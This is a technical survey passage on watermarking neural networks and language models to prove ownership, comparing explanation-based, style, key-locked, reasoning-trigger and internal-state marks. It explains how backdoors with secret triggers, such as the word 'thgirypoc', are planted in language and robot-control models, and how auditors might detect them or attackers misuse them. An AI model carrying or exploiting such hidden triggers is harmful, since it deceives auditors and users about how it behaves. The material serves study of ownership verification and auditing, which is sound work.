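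Constraining the answer tends to cost the owner the ability to prove a claim under poor conditions. A patch with a fixed target label worked in every network design that Yiming Li and colleagues tried in their earlier dataset experiments, and the owner could see its effect in the final label. The confidence mark can't be detected if the service hides its probabilities. With only the final label, the noise keys matched one time in ten, and for a single suspect, one match in ten keys has a 1% probability of occurring by chance. The domain watermark is more reliable under these conditions because the owner can count correct labels, but it needs a task that the model performs well. The owner can't count on visible probabilities or good performance, because the thief decides what the service reveals and how to train the model.

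## Moving the mark out of the model's answer

A model can carry an owner's mark and still answer correctly if the mark is in its confidence, its written reasoning or its internal states. Someone who learns the secret then gains little. But the owner needs more from a suspect service than its final answer, and sometimes needs the model's parameters. Most of these designs also leave hidden behaviour for an auditor to worry about, even though it causes no errors. Researchers tested the older designs mainly on image classifiers and the recent ones on language and robot-control models.

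### Bits in the explanation

In *Explanation as a Watermark*, Shao and colleagues hide the owner's message in the importance that a model gives to each part of one secret image. The owner divides the image into as many regions as the message has bits, then queries the suspect model with copies that have some regions blacked out. By default, each copy hides one region. The owner records the probability that the model gives the true label for each copy and fits a linear model to the results:

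w = (MᵀM + λI)⁻¹ Mᵀv

Here v lists the recorded probabilities, and each row of M describes one copy, with 1 for a visible region and 0 for a hidden one. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small number that keeps the result stable. The formula gives each region a weight so that, in each copy, the weights of the visible regions add up to roughly the recorded probability. A negative weight stands for 0, and any other weight for 1.

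The table works through an invented example with four regions and λ = 0.

| Hidden region | Probability of true label | Region's weight | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.467 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.92 | −0.053 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.487 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.033 | 0 |

When region 1 is hidden, the other three weights add up to about 0.40 (−0.053 + 0.487 − 0.033), which matches the recorded probability. The owner reads the message 1010. In a ten-class model, 0.38 can still be the highest probability, so the model may label even the masked copies correctly.

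To plant the message, the owner trains the model with the loss

loss = L(answers, true labels) + r · Σ max(0, ε − w_i · b_i)

The first term covers ordinary images and the secret image, all with their true labels. In the second, b_i is 1 or −1 depending on the bit, and r sets the term's importance. A region stops adding to the loss once its weight has the right sign and a size of at least ε, which Shao and colleagues set to 0.01. With 256 regions, hiding a region therefore only has to leave the probability about 0.01 above or below the average.

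The researchers added a small picture of the letters "AI" to already trained 18-layer classifiers by training them for another 30 passes through the data. Each range covers six kinds of secret image.

| Data | Bits | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, marked | Bits recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 90.54% | 90.37–90.53% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 90.54% | 90.11–90.54% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 90.54% | 89.04–90.47% | 98.9–100% |
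| ImageNet, 100 classes | 64 | 76.38% | 75.76–76.04% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 256 | 76.38% | 75.60–76.36% | 100% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 1,024 | 76.38% | 72.84–76.22% | 99.9–100% |

The method also works on text, where the owner hides words instead of regions. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, carried a 128-bit mark without an error, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 43.33 to 51.09.

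Unmarked classifiers matched roughly half the bits, and none passed the ownership test. Shao and colleagues argue that a forger has only a 2^−k chance of matching k bits, but their proof assumes that the forger picks images at random. A forger with a copy of the model could adjust an image until its weights encode a chosen message, much as *FIT-Print* adjusts test inputs to match a signature. The owner therefore still needs a dated record of the secret image and message.

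The published comparison of harm is less informative than it looks, because most of the gap comes from the number of secret inputs each method uses. The comparison measures accuracy on the test images and secret inputs together. On CIFAR-10, models with the 1,024-bit mark scored 89–90%, against 78–80% for models with 1,024 backdoor triggers. But the backdoored models must get about 1,024 listed images wrong, while the mark needs only one secret image.

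A more relevant worry is that someone could use the masked copies to cause errors. Shao and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that masking causes errors anyway, and that nobody can choose the resulting label. When they added correctly labelled masked copies to the training data, the model classified 99.04% of the copies correctly and kept every bit of the message.

Reading the message takes one query per bit if the service returns probabilities. If it returns only labels, the owner needs more masked copies, both to plant the message and to read it. For a 256-bit message in an ImageNet classifier, using 256 copies recovered 56.6% of the bits, barely better than chance. Using 1,024 copies recovered 73.4%, and using 4,096 recovered 94.5%.

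The mark resists changes to the model fairly well. More than 85% of the bits survived further training, and more than 90% survived the removal of up to about 40% of the neurons. Planting a second message in the ImageNet classifier reduced the owner's match to 89.9% and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. The attacker's message was 81.5% readable, which is another reason to register the original. These tests cover altered copies of the model, not new models trained on its answers.

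An auditor checking for wrong answers would miss the watermark, because the model gives the secret image its true label. But if the auditor ran an explanation tool on that image, the result might spell "AI". The explanation would be accurate, since the model does respond to the image's regions that way, but only because somebody trained it to. An attacker could use the same technique to make a model appear to rely on innocent features in selected images, so an explanation doesn't prove how a model usually decides.

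### An unusual style

In *MOVE*, Yiming Li and colleagues replace the secret input with a visual style. The owner redraws 10% of the training photographs in the style of an oil painting and keeps their correct labels. The classifier learns from these pictures much as it would from any varied training data. The owner also trains an unmarked classifier on the original photographs for comparison.

Learning the style barely changes the marked classifier's labels, so the owner trains a second classifier to recognise subtler signs. If the parameters are available, the second classifier uses the gradient for each redrawn picture, but only to tell whether a training step would move each parameter up or down.

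When the owner has no access to the suspect model's parameters, the second classifier uses the difference between the suspect's probabilities for a photograph and for its redrawn version. One difference contains too little information, so the owner also uses a flipped copy and three shifted copies of the redrawn picture. The owner then uses a t-test to check whether the second classifier labels the suspect as marked more often than the unmarked comparison model.

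The table gives p-values on CIFAR-10. The tests with parameters used 10 pictures and those with probabilities used 100, so the two columns for the style mark don't show which kind of access is better.

| Suspect model | Patch backdoor, with parameters | Style mark, with parameters | Style mark, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct copy | 10^−12 | 10^−7 | 10^−74 |
| Distilled using the training data | 0.32 | 10^−7 | 10^−24 |
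| Distilled without any data | 0.22 | 10^−5 | 10^−15 |
| Copy with further training | 0.28 | 10^−6 | 10^−14 |
| Trained on the original's labels | 0.20 | 10^−4 | 10^−3 |
| Trained on the original's probabilities | 0.23 | 10^−4 | 10^−6 |
| Independent | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The style mark survived theft by imitation, which defeated the patch backdoor. It also survived two rounds of theft, although the p-value rose to as much as 0.01. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 91.99% with the mark and 91.79% without it, but on 20 ImageNet classes the mark reduced accuracy from 82.40% to 80.40%.

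Like the domain watermark, the style mark could lead to a false accusation. An owner might accuse someone who trained a model on oil paintings for honest reasons. The independent models in these experiments were not trained on oil paintings. An owner could reduce the risk by choosing a rarer style.

Another obstacle is that gradient comparison requires access to the suspect model's parameters. It also works only between networks of the same design, so if the designs differ, the owner has to train another network to match. Li and colleagues propose an official registry of commercial models whose staff could demand the registered file. They see the test with probabilities as a first check before such a procedure.

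Of all the marks in this section, this one should worry an auditor least. The marked model still classifies a dog painted in the owner's style as a dog, so someone who learns the style can't use it to cause a chosen error. If the owner disclosed the style, the auditor could train the same kind of second classifier and confirm the mark. Otherwise, the auditor would see only that the model responds to one kind of picture a little differently from other models.

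### A backdoor that needs a key

Fu and Li keep the wrong answer but lock it away. In their *OVLA* design, the trigger does nothing until the owner adds a secret set of numbers, δ, to the parameters of one layer. If θ stands for the model's normal parameters, the loss has four parts, shown here without the constants that weight them:

loss = L(f(x; θ), y) + L(f(x'; θ), y) + L(f(x; θ + δ), y) + L(f(x'; θ + δ), y*)

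As before, x' is the image x with the trigger, and y* is the preset label. The first two parts train the locked model to give the true label whether or not the trigger is present. The third keeps the unlocked model accurate on ordinary images, and the fourth makes the trigger produce y* once the owner applies the key.

Fu and Li tried placing the key in different layers, and each range covers all of them.

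| Data | Clean accuracy, unmarked | Clean accuracy, locked | Preset label for trigger, locked | Clean accuracy, unlocked | Preset label for trigger, unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.03% | 97.87–98.07% | 9.80–9.85% | 97.00–97.94% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.67% | 78.43–81.63% | 8.95–10.48% | 67.63–80.51% | 99.99–100% |
| German traffic signs | 91.79% | 90.36–92.67% | 0.40–0.63% | 88.10–92.46% | 99.93–99.99% |

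When shown the trigger, the locked models return the preset label about as often as an unmarked model would, so a leaked trigger is useless on its own. To prove ownership, the owner unlocks the suspect model in front of a judge, who checks that the trigger works and that the model still classifies ordinary images correctly. Fu and Li allow 5% error on each check. But the unlocked CIFAR-10 models misclassified 19% to 32% of ordinary test images, so the parties would have to agree in advance which images to use.

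If owners could design the key freely, a dishonest claimant could carefully choose a change to the parameters that plants a backdoor in a model that never had one, and then claim to have found a mark in anybody's model. Fu and Li therefore want a trusted authority to calculate each key from text that the owner supplies. They tried 100 random keys on one model for each dataset, and none passed the check.

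In *OVLA*, Fu and Li describe the mark as immune to attackers who train a new model on the original's answers, in the sense that the answers don't reveal the secret. But nothing in those answers would pass the mark on to the new model either, so the thief escapes detection. The mark mostly survived further training on 20% of the original data, with one failed check across the three datasets during 100 passes.

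The delivered model that an auditor examines has an inactive backdoor. Fu and Li acknowledge that someone could activate it later by changing the parameters in a computer's memory. The attacker would need access both during training and after deployment, and anyone who can rewrite a running model has simpler ways to do damage. An operator can guard against this by checking regularly that the parameters haven't changed since the audit, which is sensible for any model.

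### Extra steps in the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives owners another place for a mark. In *R-CoT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model to add unnecessary checks to its reasoning when a question contains the word "thgirypoc" ("copyright" backwards). The answer should stay the same. To verify ownership, the owner asks a question containing this word, replaces the system prompt with a special one, and looks for the extra checks in the reasoning section of the output.

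The training doesn't supply model reasoning for the network to copy. Instead, the network writes K responses to each question, and a formula rewards correct answers, the right format and, for triggered questions, extra checks in the right place. The loss is

loss = −(1/K) · Σ (R_i − b) · log p_i

where R_i is the reward for response i, b is the average reward in the group, and p_i is the probability that the network gave to that response. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

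Zhang and colleagues tested two models on two sets of mathematics questions.

| Model | Questions | Extra checks with trigger | Accuracy with trigger | Accuracy without trigger | Accuracy, unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | GSM8K | 99.81% | 83.79% | 83.51% | 80.57% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Math10K | 99.94% | 91.54% | 94.11% | 93.49% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | GSM8K | 100% | 87.68% | 88.53% | 88.44% |
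| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Math10K | 100% | 93.01% | 93.31% | 92.57% |

The trigger lowered accuracy by at most 2.57 percentage points, so it would be a poor way to cause wrong answers. The marked models were slightly more accurate than the unmarked ones on questions without the trigger, probably because training on GSM8K improved their mathematics.

The trigger can still do some harm. Extra reasoning takes time and computing power, so someone who knows the trigger could run up an operator's bill. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much longer the responses become. They also measured accuracy only on mathematics, where a redundant check is easy to add without changing the result. In a medical or legal answer, a string of unnecessary checks might make a weak conclusion look well tested.

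The evidence of ownership has a bigger gap, because Zhang and colleagues don't report giving the special system prompt to an unmarked model. They found no extra checks in responses to untriggered questions, but an ownership dispute depends on how somebody else's model responds to triggered ones, and an unmarked model might add checks simply because the prompt encourages them. The trigger word and the special prompt always appear together during training, so even the marked model may be responding mainly to the prompt. It still added the extra checks more than 90% of the time when the trigger was corrupted with invisible characters or look-alike letters. That fits this explanation, although the model may also have learned to recognise damaged versions of the word.

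Further training weakened the mark only slightly. The extra checks still appeared for at least 95.73% of triggered questions, but the Llama model's accuracy on those questions fell to 64.36% after training on all of Math10K. A thief would have little use for a copy that inaccurate, but the same training lowered the Qwen model's accuracy by only 2.4 points.

A model that changes its behaviour on a secret trigger word still has a backdoor by the usual definition. An auditor who found the trigger could measure how it changes the model's answers, their length and their cost on the exact copy that a customer plans to use.

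### Marks in a language model's internal states

BiCoT, the method in *Echoes within the Reasoning*, marks the model's internal states at the tokens that matter most to its reasoning, which in mathematics are mainly digits. It uses no trigger words. The researchers chose to mark the reasoning rather than the final answer because the reasoning is less fragile. Across three models and four sets of questions, 26.5% of the tokens in final answers were critical, compared with 0.2% of those in the reasoning. A token was critical if removing it made the correct answer much less likely.

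The owner picks a secret direction v in the space of internal states. For each token, training adds to the loss

‖h − v‖² if the token is important, and (h · v)² otherwise

where h is the model's internal state for that token, and both h and v have length 1. The first expression equals 2 − 2 cos(h, v), so it reaches zero when h points in the secret direction. The second reaches zero when h is at right angles to it. Other parts of the loss keep the model's answers correct and its next-word probabilities close to those of the original.

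Moving the model's internal state in the secret direction slightly changes its next-token probabilities. The owner sends ordinary questions to the suspect service and reads these probabilities for a set of tokens known to be sensitive to the mark. Later training can shift all these probabilities, so the owner uses the median to estimate the typical shift and subtracts it before comparing the result with unmarked models.

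The test detected every marked model at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It still detected 94.55% after quantisation, which stores the parameters less precisely, and 98.48% when an attacker hid all the digits. Scores rose on nine benchmarks of general ability and fell on six, with changes between −5.4 and +6.1 percentage points. The mark therefore changes some answers, but the scores show no general loss of ability.

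The method works only if the service reveals the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, and the detector uses 40 of them. The researchers argue that a thief who hid these probabilities would lose customers who depend on them. That may be true of a general-purpose service, but a thief selling a simple chatbot could easily return only text.

*SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) stores the mark in facts the model has already learned. Suppose the model correctly completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The owner creates two random directions at right angles, one for 0 and one for 1, and edits the model so that its internal state for "Paris" moves towards the direction for the bit being stored, while preserving the probability of "France". A 64-bit mark uses 64 such facts, each with its own pair of directions.

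An owner with access to the model's internal states reads a bit by checking which of the two directions is closer. Without that access, the owner uses the scores the service assigns to certain next tokens, after correcting for changes since release. In tests on six language models, Dai and colleagues distinguished derived models from independent ones without error. After attempts to remove the mark, including further training, distillation and merging with another model, they misread an average of 0.95% of bits with internal access and 1.21% without it.

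Dai and colleagues recommend accepting a claim only if every bit matches, but with those error rates, this rule could reject a real owner's claim. If errors were independent, a 64-bit mark with a 1.21% error rate would be recovered without error only about 46% of the time. Allowing up to three wrong bits would raise this to about 99%, while a random string would pass only about twice in 10^15 attempts. Dai and colleagues also suggest error-correcting codes, which add extra bits so that the owner can correct a few errors.

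Neither method gives an outsider a phrase that forces a wrong answer. A thief with a leaked list of SEAL's facts would know where to edit, but a customer who asks about Paris would still get the answer "France". Auditors could find traces if they had the original unmarked model to compare against. In BiCoT, for example, the states at important tokens form an unusually tight cluster. But auditors couldn't tell from a cluster or an edited fact why it was there. Dai and colleagues adapted their editing method from one that changes the facts a model gives, so an auditor who found an edit near "Paris" would still have to check the model's answers about the city.

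### Robots and the two modes

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, study robot-control models that turn camera images and a written instruction into seven numbers: three for a change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. A wrong answer from one of these models is a physical movement, so an ordinary backdoor watermark would make the robot do something odd whenever the trigger came into view. Fingerprints are also unreliable for these models because two independent models that succeed at the same task may produce much the same movements.

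GuardVLA hides a six-bit message as faint noise in the camera images used for training but leaves the correct movements unchanged. This is meant to leave traces of the message in the model's internal processing without connecting it to any action. The owner then reads those traces by temporarily replacing two of the model's parts.

In normal mode, the vision component processes the image, and a connecting layer called the projector passes the result to a language model. An action head then converts the language model's output into movement. In verification mode, the examiner swaps in a different projector and replaces the action head with a classifier, so the model can't move the robot and outputs only the probability that it carries the mark.

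To build the replacement parts, the owner trains two more models: a clean one, and a "noise" one whose training images contain random other messages. The new projector should make the clean and noise models look alike and the marked model look different. Part of its loss is

max(0, d(clean, noise) − d(clean, marked) + 0.5)

where d is the distance between the projector's outputs for two models. This reaches zero once the marked model is at least 0.5 further from the clean model than the noise model is. The noise model matters because without it the classifier might learn to detect any hidden message, not just the owner's.

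The examiner first runs the suspect model in normal mode to check that it still performs its tasks, then switches modes and averages the classifier's output over many trials. Sun and colleagues tested three control models on a standard set of object-handling tasks. They report that the marked models still performed them and that the mark remained detectable after further training.

Six bits allow only 64 messages, so if 65 owners used the same hiding tool, at least two would share a message. A larger scheme would need longer messages, and probably a registry to keep owners from choosing the same message.

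The swap also requires the accused company to let the examiner connect new parts inside its model, although the company needn't hand over all the parameters. An ordinary customer's interface, which accepts images and returns movements, isn't enough. A company that has stolen a model could refuse, or could connect the examiner to a different vision component from the one its robots use.

In normal mode, the robot should move the same way with and without the hidden message, since the training data pairs marked images with correct actions. That is worth testing directly, because a small change in a gripper's path could matter near a person. The auditor should also check who can use the interface for swapping parts, because anyone able to install a new action head on a working robot would have far more control over it than the watermark could give them.
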